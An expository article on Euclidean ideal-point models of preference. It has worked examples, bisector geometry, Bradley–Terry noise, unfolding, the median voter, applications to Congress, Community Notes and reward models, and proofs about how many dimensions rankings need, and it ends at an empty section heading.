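# Euclidean models of preference and the errors they introduce

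## What does it mean to place preferences in Euclidean space?

A Euclidean preference model, or ideal-point model, represents people and the things they choose among as points in one shared space. Each person has an ideal point, which represents what they would like best, and prefers whichever alternative is closer to it. Political scientists apply the model to voters and candidates, psychologists to tastes, and machine-learning researchers to the human judgements from which AI systems learn. The model replaces a long list of each person's preferences with a few coordinates, but some combinations of preferences do not fit any arrangement of points in a space with the chosen number of dimensions.

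Euclidean models start from rankings, which contain no geometry. An alternative is anything a person can prefer, such as a candidate, a film, or an answer from a chatbot. A ranking orders all m alternatives from best to worst without ties. There are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), or 6 for three alternatives and 3,628,800 for ten. A profile lists the ranking of each of the n members of a group.

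Geometry comes in with an embedding, a list of numbers that gives an item or a person a position in space, and that an algorithm usually learns from data. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, call a profile d-Euclidean if some placement of all the people and all the alternatives in d dimensions reproduces every ranking in it. Write $x_a$ for the location of alternative a and $w_i$ for the ideal point of person i. The condition is that, for every person and every pair of alternatives,

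$$i \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b \iff \|x_a - w_i\| < \|x_b - w_i\|,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. One person's ranking on its own is never a problem, since one can always set the alternatives at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on from that person. The difficulty is that a single placement of the alternatives has to serve all n people at once, and each further person brings only one more point to adjust.

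### A line and a plane

Suppose three alternatives lie on a line, with a at 0, b at 4 and c at 10. A person whose ideal point is 1 has distances 1, 3 and 9 to them, and so ranks a first, then b, then c (abc for short). An ideal point of 3 gives distances 3, 1 and 7 and the ranking bac. At 6 the distances are 6, 2 and 4, which gives bca, and at 9 they are 9, 5 and 1, which gives cba.

Only four of the six possible rankings can occur. A person's ranking changes only where their position crosses the midpoint between two alternatives, and the midpoints are 2 (between a and b), 5 (between a and c) and 7 (between b and c). These divide the line into four intervals, each with its own ranking. The two missing rankings, acb and cab, are those that put b last. They cannot occur because b lies between a and c, and an alternative that lies between two others is never anyone's last choice of the three.

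A second dimension removes this restriction for three alternatives. Put a at (0, 0), b at (6, 0) and c at (2, 6), and add three people:

| Person | Ideal point | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 4.12 | 5.00 | abc |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 5.83 | 3.16 | 4.24 | bca |
| 3 | (1, 4) | 4.12 | 6.40 | 2.24 | cab |

Each alternative is somebody's last choice here, so no line can hold this profile. It is 2-Euclidean and not 1-Euclidean.

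### Why each pair of alternatives makes one straight cut

The midpoints on the line are a special case of something that holds in any number of dimensions. Distances are never negative, so comparing two distances comes to the same thing as comparing their squares, and squares are easier to handle. Expanding one of them gives

$$\|x_a - w\|^2 = \|x_a\|^2 - 2\,w\cdot x_a + \|w\|^2,$$

where the dot is the inner product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up. Now subtract this from the same expression for b. The term $\|w\|^2$ appears in both and drops out:

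$$\|x_b - w\|^2 - \|x_a - w\|^2 = 2\,w\cdot(x_a - x_b) + \|x_b\|^2 - \|x_a\|^2.$$

The person prefers a when the right-hand side is positive and b when it is negative. The ideal point w appears there only to the first power, so the positions where the expression equals zero, which are equally far from a and b, form a flat set called the bisector. The bisector is a point in one dimension, a line in two, and a hyperplane in general. It passes through the midpoint of the segment joining a and b, at right angles to that segment.

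Someone's answer to "a or b?" therefore shows which side of the flat bisector between a and b their ideal point lies on, which is how *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats such questions. The m(m − 1)/2 bisectors divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking. In the plane example, the bisectors are the lines x = 3 (for a and b), x + 3y = 10 (for a and c) and 2x − 3y = −1 (for b and c). They meet at (3, 7/3), which is equally far from all three alternatives, and the six wedges around that point correspond to the six rankings. With more alternatives in the same plane, the possible rankings soon outnumber the regions, so nobody in the model can hold the rankings that have no region.

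Each region of ideal points that share a ranking is an intersection of half-spaces and hence convex. The model therefore implies that if two people share a ranking, so does everyone whose ideal point lies on the segment between theirs, which is a substantive claim about people that can be false.

The other consequence is that the swap distance between two people's rankings equals the number of bisectors that separate their ideal points. The swap distance, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently, or equivalently the smallest number of exchanges of neighbouring alternatives that turns one ranking into the other. The people at 1 and at 6 on the line have the midpoints 2 and 5 between them, and their rankings abc and bca differ on two pairs. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) measures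 the model's error in swap distance. Divided by the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, the swap distance is the probability that two rankings disagree about a pair drawn at random.

### Distant ideal points and cosine similarity

Much machine-learning software never computes a distance. It takes the inner product of a person's vector with an item's vector and ranks items by the result. This looks like a rival model, but it is a limiting case of the Euclidean one. Let the ideal point move away from the origin in a fixed direction u, so that w = tu with t growing, and divide the difference of squared distances by 2t:

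$$u\cdot(x_a - x_b) + \frac{\|x_b\|^2 - \|x_a\|^2}{2t}.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero. Once t is large enough, the sign depends only on which alternative has the larger inner product with u (leaving exact ties aside).

In the plane example, let u point along the horizontal axis. The inner products are then the horizontal coordinates, 0 for a, 6 for b and 2 for c, which gives the ranking bca. A person at (5, 0) ranks them bac, because c's height puts it farther away than a. Anyone on the axis beyond (10, 0) ranks them bca. A very distant ideal point describes someone who always wants more of some quality, and the inner-product model can describe only such people. An alternative strictly inside the triangle formed by three others can never come first in that model, but in the distance model it comes first for anyone whose ideal point is at the same location.

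Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends on the angle between them alone. If every item vector has the same length L, then

$$\|x_a - w\|^2 = L^2 + \|w\|^2 - 2\,w\cdot x_a,$$

and the only part that varies from item to item is the inner product, which is now proportional to the cosine. The nearest item is then the one with the highest cosine, and the whole ranking agrees. As Thorburn and colleagues point out, results about the Euclidean model therefore carry over to systems that rank normalised embeddings by cosine. They do not carry over automatically when lengths differ. For a person at (1, 0), the item at (10, 1) has a cosine of 0.995 and the item at (1, 1) only 0.71, yet the first is nine times as far away.

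### Order or amount

Everything so far uses only the order of the distances. On this ordinal reading, squaring the distances, taking their logarithms or applying any other increasing function leaves every ranking unchanged. So does moving, rotating or uniformly stretching the whole picture. We cannot tell from the ranking bac alone whether someone stands at 2.1 or 4.9 on the line above.

On the cardinal reading, distance measures loss. The person at 3, who ranks c last, loses 7 if c wins and 1 if b does, so it makes sense to add these losses to other people's and find the alternative with the smallest total. This is a much stronger assumption than the ordinal reading, because squared distance fits the same rankings equally well but would make the losses 49 and 1. A good fit to rankings is evidence only for the ordinal reading, and work that uses the model often shifts from one reading to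 the other.

### Adding noise

Real people do not answer the same question the same way every time, least of all when the options are close. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each alternative a score r and sets

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

The log-odds of choosing a over b then equal the difference of the scores, $r_a - r_b$. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*), so the scores have no natural zero.

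An ideal-point model can be made noisy by setting each option's score to minus its squared distance from the person's ideal point. On the line, someone at 2.1, just past the midpoint between a and b, has squared distances of 4.41 and 3.61 and picks b 69% of the time. Someone at 3 picks b more than 99.9% of the time. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form, in which the probability can be any increasing function of the difference in squared distances that equals one half when the difference is zero. By the bisector derivation, that difference is linear in the ideal point.

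The scale of the coordinates now matters. If we double every coordinate, the person formerly at 2.1 picks b 96% of the time, although no ranking has changed. Choice frequencies therefore provide information about the sizes of distances that a single ranking does not, if the assumed link between distance and probability is right.

A reward model gives each response of an AI system a numerical score. Developers train it on human comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the standard form, each response has one score for everybody, and disagreement between people counts as noise.

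### Cycles in one person and cycles in a group

Suppose somebody prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. These preferences are intransitive, so they do not form a ranking. No ideal point can produce them, because a point nearer to a than to b and nearer to b than to c must also be nearer to a than to c. Even a noisy model such as Bradley–Terry cannot make all three preferences more likely than not, because the score differences $r_a - r_b$, $r_b - r_c$ and $r_c - r_a$ add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists intransitivity among the ways human judgements violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, and traces it to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

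A majority cycle looks the same on paper but has a different cause. The three people placed in the plane earlier have the rankings abc, bca and cab. Persons 1 and 3 prefer a to b, persons 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and persons 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so the two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Yet each person has a consistent ranking and an ideal point, and the Euclidean model holds exactly. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

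A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. The group in the plane has none. For three people at 1, 3 and 9 on the line, the Condorcet winner is b, which beats both a and c by two votes to one.

The two kinds of cycle are hard to tell apart when the data don't record who made each judgement. Pooling the answers of the three people in the plane gives a over b in two thirds of judgements, b over c in two thirds, and c over a in two thirds. A single erratic person could have produced exactly the same data.

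### Three quantities that all go by the name of error

When three people each rank a different one of three alternatives last, no line can represent all their rankings, because one person will always rank the middle alternative last. The best position for that person gets one of their three pairs wrong, which is one pair in nine for the group. If we poll three million people, with a million holding each ranking, the best line still gets one pair in nine wrong. This is representational error, the disagreement between the true preferences and the best model of the chosen kind. More data cannot remove it, but a richer model can. In this example, placing the people and alternatives in a plane reduces it to zero.

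Adding dimensions does not help, however, when the model gives each item a single score for the whole group. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled judgements above gives a, b and c equal scores, so it predicts 50% where the true figure is 67%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into the part caused by the embedding merging distinct responses and the part that no single score per response could avoid.

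Estimation error comes from having too few comparisons or noisy ones. Pukdee and colleagues distinguish it precisely from representational error for Bradley–Terry models. With unlimited data, the fitted model converges to the member of its family closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Any gap between that limit and the true probabilities is representational error. The distance between a fit on finite data and the limit is estimation error, which depends on how lopsided the comparisons are and how well they connect the items. Adding dimensions reduces representational error but tends to raise estimation error, because more coordinates must be estimated from the same data.

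Metric distortion is a property of a voting rule, not a modelling error. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) assumes that voters and candidates have positions in some space, not necessarily a Euclidean one, and that distance measures how bad a candidate is for a voter. The rule's only input is the voters' rankings of the candidates. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio between the total distance from voters to the candidate it elects and the total distance to the best candidate.

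*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two candidates, a and b, are a distance of 1 apart. One voter prefers a and the other prefers b. The first voter may be at a and the second at the midpoint, with the tie broken in favor of b. The total distance is then 0.5 to a and 1.5 to b. If the positions are mirrored, the totals are reversed. Both arrangements produce the same pair of ballots, so a rule that always elects the same candidate from the same ballots can elect one whose total distance is three times the minimum, even though the spatial model describes both voters perfectly.

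## Why are preferences modelled as ideal points?

Economists and psychologists arrived at ideal points separately, while working on different problems. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described two shops competing on a street. If their prices are equal, every customer walks to the nearer shop, so each shop gains by moving towards its rival, until both stand in the middle. Hotelling suggested that political parties might do the same. The economist Duncan Black applied similar geometry to committees in 1948. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs replaced the street with a left–right spectrum along which parties compete for votes.

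Downs's prediction that parties converge on the median voter assumes not only that voters have ideal points but also that politicians care only about winning. Steven Levitt (1996) compared US senators from different parties who represented the same state, and so the same median voter. Their voting records were barely more alike than those of randomly paired senators. This is evidence that politicians care about more than winning, but it doesn't rule out voters having ideal points.

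From 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs worked out how to recover the positions of people and options on a line from the people's rankings alone, a technique he called unfolding. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Coombs (2024), his system centred on unfolding, the ideal-point model and the "ordered metric", a scale on which the order of some distances is known but not their sizes. Elkind and colleagues credit Bennett and Hays (1960) with extending unfolding to several dimensions.

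Coombs needed a model based on nearness because many attitudes do not follow "more is better". The Personality Project's *A Theory of Data*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, contrasts ability tests with attitude questions. Ability works like a high jump, where anyone who clears a high bar can also clear the lower ones. But people in the middle are the most likely to agree that "my room neatness is about average", while both the very messy and the very tidy reject the statement.

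### Unfolding five rankings

We can picture the alternatives as knots on a string. If we pick up the string at someone's ideal point and let both sides hang down together, the knots appear in order of their distance from that point, with the nearest at the top. This order is the person's ranking. Coombs called the ranking an individual scale, or I scale, and the flat string the joint scale, or J scale. Unfolding means working out the J scale from several people's I scales.

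Suppose five people rank four candidates as follows. The last column gives a solution, which the steps below derive.

| Person | Ranking | Position on the recovered line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | acdb | 2.5 |
| 2 | dabc | 5.5 |
| 3 | cadb | 1 |
| 4 | adbc | 4.5 |
| 5 | bdac | 7.5 |

If the options lie on a line, everyone's last choice is at one end. Only b and c are ranked last, so they must be the two ends. Person 3 ranks c first, and anyone whose favourite is at an end must rank the rest in their order along the line, so the line runs c, a, d, b. Person 5 ranks b first and gives the reverse order, as the model requires.

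Next we place the people by counting how many of the six midpoints lie to the left of each one. Person 3 has none, person 1 has one (because they prefer a to c), person 4 has three, person 2 has four and person 5 has all six. Their order from left to right is therefore 3, 1, 4, 2, 5.

The rankings also contain some information about spacing. Person 4 prefers b to c, and so stands to the right of the midpoint between them, but also prefers a to d, and so stands to the left of that midpoint. If the letters stand for positions and w for the ideal point, then

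$$\frac{c+b}{2} < w < \frac{a+d}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b-d < a-c.$$

The gap between d and b must be smaller than the gap between c and a. Placing c at 0, a at 4, d at 6 and b at 8 satisfies this, and the positions in the table then reproduce all five rankings. Many other placements with the same order of midpoints would also reproduce them.

If a sixth person had the ranking dacb, no single spacing would fit everyone. This ranking is consistent with the order c, a, d, b on the line, since preference falls on both sides of d. But it requires the gap between d and b to be larger than the gap between c and a, and person 4's ranking requires the opposite. The Personality Project's chapter gives an example of the same conflict in preferences about family size. One person ranks the number of children 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 0, and another ranks it 3, 2, 1, 0, 4, 5. The first ranking implies that the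 step from 0 to 2 children is psychologically larger than the step from 3 to 5, and the second implies that it is smaller.

The number of possible spacings grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993), in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, counts two possible orders of the midpoints for four alternatives in a given sequence, 12 for five, and about 4.5 billion for nine. Hettmansperger and Thomas (2025), in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*, call inferring the joint scale from rankings a major problem, because one ranking fits more than one scale. Real data also contain rankings that fit no common line, so van Blokland-Vogelesang's procedure looks for the line with the smallest total swap distance to the rankings people gave.

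### Few numbers, many predictions

A model that places 1,000 people and 100 alternatives in a plane has (1,000 + 100) × 2 = 2,200 coordinates, four of which only fix the origin, orientation and scale. If the model is right, these coordinates determine how each person would answer all 4,950 possible questions of the form "a or b?", almost five million answers in total.

It can therefore predict comparisons that nobody has asked about. On the line recovered above, someone who prefers d to a has an ideal point to the right of 5, and so also to the right of the midpoints 2, 3 and 4. This person must therefore prefer a, d and b to c.

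Jamieson and Nowak calculated how many fewer answers an ideal-point model requires when the positions of the alternatives are known and only the person's ideal point is unknown. Without any geometry, 100 alternatives have 100! possible rankings, and identifying one of them takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers in the worst case. In a plane, the bisectors between pairs of alternatives leave only about 12 million possible rankings, so the minimum falls to 24. For $m$ alternatives in $d$ dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows roughly like $m^{2d}$, so the minimum grows in proportion to $d \log m$.

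Their algorithm comes close to this minimum by skipping questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. It takes the alternatives in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked. Earlier answers confine the ideal point to a region. If the bisector for the next pair misses that region, the answer is already determined; otherwise the algorithm poses the question, and the answer shrinks the region. Once k alternatives have been ranked, the chance that a given comparison with the next one requires a question is of order d/k². There are k such comparisons, so each new alternative requires about d/k questions, and adding these up gives the d log m total. In simulations with 100 alternatives and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

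Choosing the questions at random loses nearly all of this advantage. At least d bisectors bound each region, and a random list of questions identifies the ranking only if it includes every pair whose bisector bounds that ranking's region. For 100 alternatives in a plane, the list must contain about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs to have a one-half chance of doing so.

Jamieson and Nowak's one test on human judgements gave weaker results. They took 100 audio signals whose similarity people had rated, embedded them in two dimensions, and tried to rank the signals by similarity to each one in turn. Even with all the data, the embedding disagreed with the human judgements on 23% of pairs. The algorithm asked about 14.5% of the pairs and got 31% wrong. In three dimensions the two error rates were 21% and 29%. Most of the error was therefore already present when all the data were used, and asking fewer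 questions added eight percentage points. Similarity between sounds is also easier to represent geometrically than preference is.

A two-dimensional model is also attractive because people can look at it. The Personality Project's chapter uses a scaling program to turn the airline distances between nine American cities into a map, with Boston on the left and Seattle on the right. Flipping both axes produces the familiar map. The data do not determine a map's orientation, so the reader supplies the axis labels, such as "left–right".

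### The median voter

In one dimension, ideal points also guarantee a stable majority choice. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter is the one whose ideal point is in the middle. The midpoint between any two alternatives separates their supporters, and the side containing the median voter contains a majority. The median voter therefore agrees with the majority on every pair, so the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

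The median of the five people above is person 4, whose ranking is adbc. Majority votes between pairs give the same order, with a beating d by three to two, d beating b by four to one, and b beating c by three to two.

Black's result assumes only that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a voter ranks alternatives lower and lower moving away from a favourite in either direction. It does not require preferences to depend on distance. Elkind and colleagues illustrate the assumption with income tax, where it would be odd for a politician whose favourite rate is 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third. If the median voter's favourite is x, then x beats any alternative to its left, because voters whose favourite is x or lies to its right all prefer x, and they are a majority. The same argument works for alternatives to the right. With an even number of voters, several alternatives between the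 two middle favourites may tie.

If the options lie on a line with spacing common to all voters, the majority's entire ranking is the same as the median voter's, a result Van Blokland-Vogelesang credits to Coombs and Goodman, both in 1954. Single-peakedness alone does not guarantee this. For example, persons 3, 4 and 6 have the rankings cadb, adbc and dacb, but their majority ranking is adcb, which none of them holds.

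Choosing the median voter's favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie. A voter left of the median who claims to be farther left does not change it, and one who claims to be on the right can only move it to the right, away from what that voter wants. In two or more dimensions, a majority winner is no longer guaranteed, as the example of three people in the plane in the previous section showed.

### Congress on a line

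The best-known measurement of ideal points comes from the US Congress. Since the 1980s, the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal have estimated legislators' positions from roll calls, which record how each member voted. Their method, NOMINATE, gives every legislator an ideal point and every roll call two positions, one for "yea" and one for "nay". A legislator's utility from a position falls along a bell-shaped curve as its distance from the ideal point grows, and random noise accounts for votes that distance doesn't predict. For the period from 1789 to 1985, one dimension classified about 83% of individual votes correctly, and two dimensions classified about 85%.

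A rule that ignores position and predicts that every member votes with the winning side also does quite well. If a third of the members lose in a typical roll call, this rule is right 67% of the time. Ideal points cut errors by about half, from 33% to 17%, and that reduction is a better summary of what they contribute than the 83% accuracy figure.

Even so, the fit is weak evidence of what legislators privately prefer. If party leaders could make every member vote with the party, a model with one point per party on a single line would classify every vote correctly. Leaders also influence which questions come to a vote, so a dispute that divides both parties internally may never reach the floor.

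The geometric test is also weaker than it looks. In the unfolding example, four positions had to produce six midpoints, so a single extra ranking could refute the line. Each roll call has its own two positions, so its cut can go wherever it fits best. The model is therefore tested only on whether one cut per vote can separate the yeas from the nays, and a model built on inner products with a free threshold for each vote would pass equally well. One cut on a line cannot reproduce a roll call in which the centre supports a bill but both extremes oppose it, the left because it does too little and the right because it does too much. A two-position model counts many of the individual votes in such a roll call as mistakes.

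### What would justify the model

Another way to defend ideal points is to identify the properties of preferences that would make distance the right description. In *Foundations of Spatial Preferences* (2011), the political economist Jon Eguia asks when objects with several attributes can be placed in space so that a person's utility falls with squared Euclidean distance from the person's ideal point. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this, and for related measures such as city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. The conditions are more demanding when several people must share one placement.

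The important restriction comes from squared distance being a sum with one term per axis. A deviation on one axis adds the same amount to the sum whatever the positions on the other axes. Someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish therefore has no ideal point in a space with one axis for food and one for wine. A different set of axes might represent this diner's preferences, but the same axes would also have to work for everybody else.

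Straight-line distance also leaves no room for an alternative that everyone considers shoddy. Yaron Azrieli (2011), in *Axioms for Euclidean Preferences with a Valence Dimension*, characterises the rankings that arise when each alternative has a position and a quality score v, and people rank alternatives by

$$v_a - \|x_a - w\|^2.$$

The quality score only adds a constant to the comparison of two alternatives, so the cut between them stays flat but no longer has to pass through the midpoint. On the line in the previous section, a is at 0, b at 4 and c at 10. If everyone marks b down by 30, the cut between a and b moves from 2 to 5.75, the cut between b and c moves from 7 to 4.5, and the cut between a and c stays at 5. The possible rankings become abc, acb, cab and cba, so people can now put b last but can no longer put it first.

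We get the same result by placing b √30 (about 5.5) above the line and leaving every person on it. A quality term is therefore an extra dimension on which people do not differ.

### Polis, Community Notes and recommender systems

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, draws maps of opinion that look like ideal-point maps but don't imply that participants prefer the statements nearest to them. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements written by other participants. Polis then uses principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, to find the two directions along which the voting records vary most. Each participant's coordinates are weighted sums of their votes, so the map is a linear projection. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups using the distances between them. Two people close together on the map have tended to vote alike.

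Community Notes, the system by which the social network X attaches user-written corrections to posts, uses an inner product. Contributors rate proposed notes for helpfulness, and the core algorithm that X has published predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is an overall average, $i_u$ measures how generously the user rates, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a line that the algorithm learns from the ratings, without any political labels. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the user and the note are on the same side of zero. The term $i_n$ is the helpfulness that shared viewpoint does not explain, and a note needs a high $i_n$ to appear publicly. If only users on one side rate a note as helpful, the product term accounts for most of that support and $i_n$ rises little.

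This formula is closer to the ideal-point model than it looks. Since

$$f_u f_n = \tfrac12 f_u^2 + \tfrac12 f_n^2 - \tfrac12 (f_u - f_n)^2,$$

and $\tfrac12 f_u^2$ is the same for every note that one user sees, each user's predicted order of notes is the order given by squared distance plus a quality score for each note. Community Notes thus fits Azrieli's kind of model in one dimension, and decides what to publish by a quality term instead of by position.

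Many recommender systems share this structure. Matrix factorisation, which became popular during the film-rating Netflix Prize (2006–2009), gives every user and every film a vector and predicts a rating from their inner product plus an average for each. Here too the film's average acts as a quality term. Some later systems drop this term and keep only the inner product, which favours items with long vectors, as the limiting case in the previous section showed. A smaller group uses distances instead of inner products. *Collaborative Metric Learning* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2017) moves users closer to the items they liked and further from other items, so two items close to the same user must also be close to each other.

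## How many dimensions does a set of rankings need?

Anyone who fits an ideal-point model has to decide how many dimensions it will have. According to Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, economists and political scientists usually choose between one and three. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004; journal version 2007), in *Euclidean preferences*, found that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough for any profile, where n is the number of people and m is the number of alternatives. Some profiles need that many dimensions, or only one fewer.

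Three people's rankings of 1,000 films always fit in three dimensions, and so do three million people's rankings of four candidates. A thousand people's rankings of 100 alternatives may need 99 dimensions. People with identical rankings can share an ideal point, so each different ranking needs to be counted only once.

### Two placements that always work

One way to fit any profile is to give each person an axis of their own. On person i's axis, an alternative's coordinate is minus its place in that person's ranking, so the favourite is at −1, the second choice at −2, and so on. The person stands on the positive side of the same axis, at a distance t from the origin. Zeitlin and Coupette give an example with t = 10, in which person 1 has the ranking abcde and person 2 has the ranking bdeac:

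| Alternative | Position | Distance to person 1, at (10, 0) | Distance to person 2, at (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−1, −4) | 11.70 | 14.04 |
| b | (−2, −1) | 12.04 | 11.18 |
| c | (−3, −5) | 13.93 | 15.30 |
| d | (−4, −2) | 14.14 | 12.65 |
| e | (−5, −3) | 15.30 | 13.93 |

To see why this works, write $r_i(a)$ for the place of a in person i's ranking. The squared distance between them is

$$(t + r_i(a))^2 + \sum_{k \neq i} r_k(a)^2.$$

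The first term depends on the person's own ranking, and the sum depends on everybody else's. Going down one place in the person's own ranking adds at least 2t + 3 to the first term, while the sum can differ between two alternatives by at most (n − 1)(m² − 1). If t is large enough, the person's own ranking therefore determines the order of the distances. With two people and five alternatives, any t above 10.5 is enough for all possible rankings, and the profile in the table needs only a t above 8.5. At t = 5, person 2 would be closer to a (9.06) than to e (9.43), even though person 2 prefers e.

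These are the distant ideal points from the first section, with a separate direction for each person. The placement is just the ballots expressed as coordinates, and it doesn't show anything that the people have in common.

The other way to fit any profile puts the alternatives at the corners of a simplex, the family of shapes that begins with the triangle and the tetrahedron. The algebra is easiest with m coordinates. Put the first alternative at (1, 0, …, 0), the second at (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on. All m points lie in the flat set where the coordinates add up to 1, and this set has only m − 1 dimensions. For an ideal point w in the same set,

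$$\|x_a - w\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 1 - 2w_a,$$

where $w_a$ is the coordinate of w that belongs to a. Only the last term varies from one alternative to another, so the person prefers whichever alternative has the larger coordinate. Someone who ranks four alternatives bdac can stand at (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3). Every one of the m! rankings has a point like this, so a single placement of the alternatives serves any number of people.

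The alternatives don't have to be evenly spaced. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Bulteau and Chen, 2022) points out that any three alternatives not on one line allow all six rankings in a plane. Similarly, any four alternatives not in one plane allow all 24 rankings in three dimensions.

In the simplex placement, an ideal point is a list of scores, one for each alternative. With 100 alternatives, it has 99 free coordinates. A model this large can reproduce any consistent ranking, so it cannot predict anything about one person's ranking from other people's. It therefore no longer reduces the number of questions each person must answer, which is what made ideal points attractive.

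### Other ways of measuring distance

Straight-line distance is one of a family of measures called p-norms. A p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the differences along each axis, each raised to the power p. Straight-line distance is the case p = 2 and city-block distance is p = 1. As p grows, the result approaches the largest single difference. Zeitlin and Coupette prove that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough for every p-norm. The city-block case was already known, and *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (2022) credits it to Chen and co-authors.

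City-block distance (p = 1) needs its own construction because the rank coordinates don't work for it. Under a p-norm, going down one place in a person's own ranking adds at least (t + 2)^p − (t + 1)^p to the pth power of the distance. For any p above 1, this quantity grows without limit as t grows. At p = 1 it is always 1, so moving people farther away doesn't help. The required t grows exponentially as p approaches 1. For two people and five alternatives, the t that works for every profile rises from 10.5 at p = 2 to about 2.9 million at p = 1.1.

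Zeitlin and Coupette also show that any two rankings fit in a plane under any norm, including norms outside this family, and they conjecture the general case. All of these results establish how many dimensions are enough. They don't show that real preferences would need fewer dimensions under a different measure of distance, and Zeitlin and Coupette say it is unclear whether switching measures would improve accuracy.

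### Why circular profiles need so many dimensions

As shown earlier, the three rankings abc, bca and cab do not fit on a line, because each alternative is somebody's last choice and the middle one never can be. In a plane, they also have a perfectly symmetrical placement. Put the three people at the corners of a triangle whose sides are 4 long, and put one alternative on each side of the triangle:

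| | Position | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (abc) | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3.61 |
| Person 2 (bca) | (4, 0) | 3.61 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 3 (cab) | (2, 3.46) | 3 | 3.61 | 1 |

Here a is at (0.5, 0.87), b is at (3, 0) and c is at (2.5, 2.60). Each alternative is 1 unit from the person who likes it best, 3 units from the person at the other end of the side it lies on, and √13 (about 3.61) units from the person at the opposite corner.

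This profile, which also produced the majority cycle in the first section, is the smallest interesting example of a circular profile. A circular profile of size k consists of k rankings of k alternatives, where each ranking after the first is made by moving the top alternative of the previous ranking to the end. For k = 4, the rankings are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Elkind and colleagues credit Bogomolnaia and Laslier with showing that a circular profile of size k never fits in k − 2 dimensions.

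The argument extends the one about the middle alternative, which we can restate as an equation. Put a at 0, b at 4 and c at 10, so that b = 0.6a + 0.4c. For every ideal point w on the line,

$$0.6\,(a-w)^2 - (b-w)^2 + 0.4\,(c-w)^2 = 24.$$

The left-hand side is 0.6 − 9 + 32.4 = 24 at w = 1 and 48.6 − 25 + 0.4 = 24 at w = 9. The squared distance to b is always 24 less than a weighted average of the other two squared distances, so b can never be the farthest of the three.

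Any k points in k − 2 dimensions satisfy an equation of the same kind. There are always weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, not all zero, that add up to zero and for which $\sum_j \lambda_j x_j = 0$. In the example they are 0.6, −1 and 0.4. When we expand the squared distances, both terms that contain the ideal point drop out:

$$\sum_j \lambda_j \|x_j - w\|^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j \|x_j\|^2.$$

The weighted sum on the left therefore has the same value for every person.

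We can arrange the alternatives in a circle, in the order of the first ranking, and go round once, keeping a running total of the weights. The total returns to zero, so if we start just after the point where it is lowest, it never falls below zero. In a circular profile, somebody's ranking begins there. Distances increase down that ranking, and positive weights on closer alternatives cover the negative ones, so this person's weighted sum is negative. Starting just after the highest point gives another person, whose weighted sum is positive by the same reasoning. But the sum has to be the same for everybody, so the profile cannot fit. In the example the sum is 24, which rules out the person with the ranking cab, who puts b last.

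A circular profile of size k therefore needs at least k − 1 dimensions, and the simplex placement shows that k − 1 are enough. Deleting people or alternatives from a correct placement leaves the rest correct, so a larger profile needs at least as many dimensions as any profile inside it. If six people's rankings of six films form a circular profile, a database of a million people that includes those six needs at least five dimensions. An exact fit is therefore a very strict standard. The next section covers how many comparisons a plane would get wrong, which this standard does not measure.

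### Three people and eight alternatives

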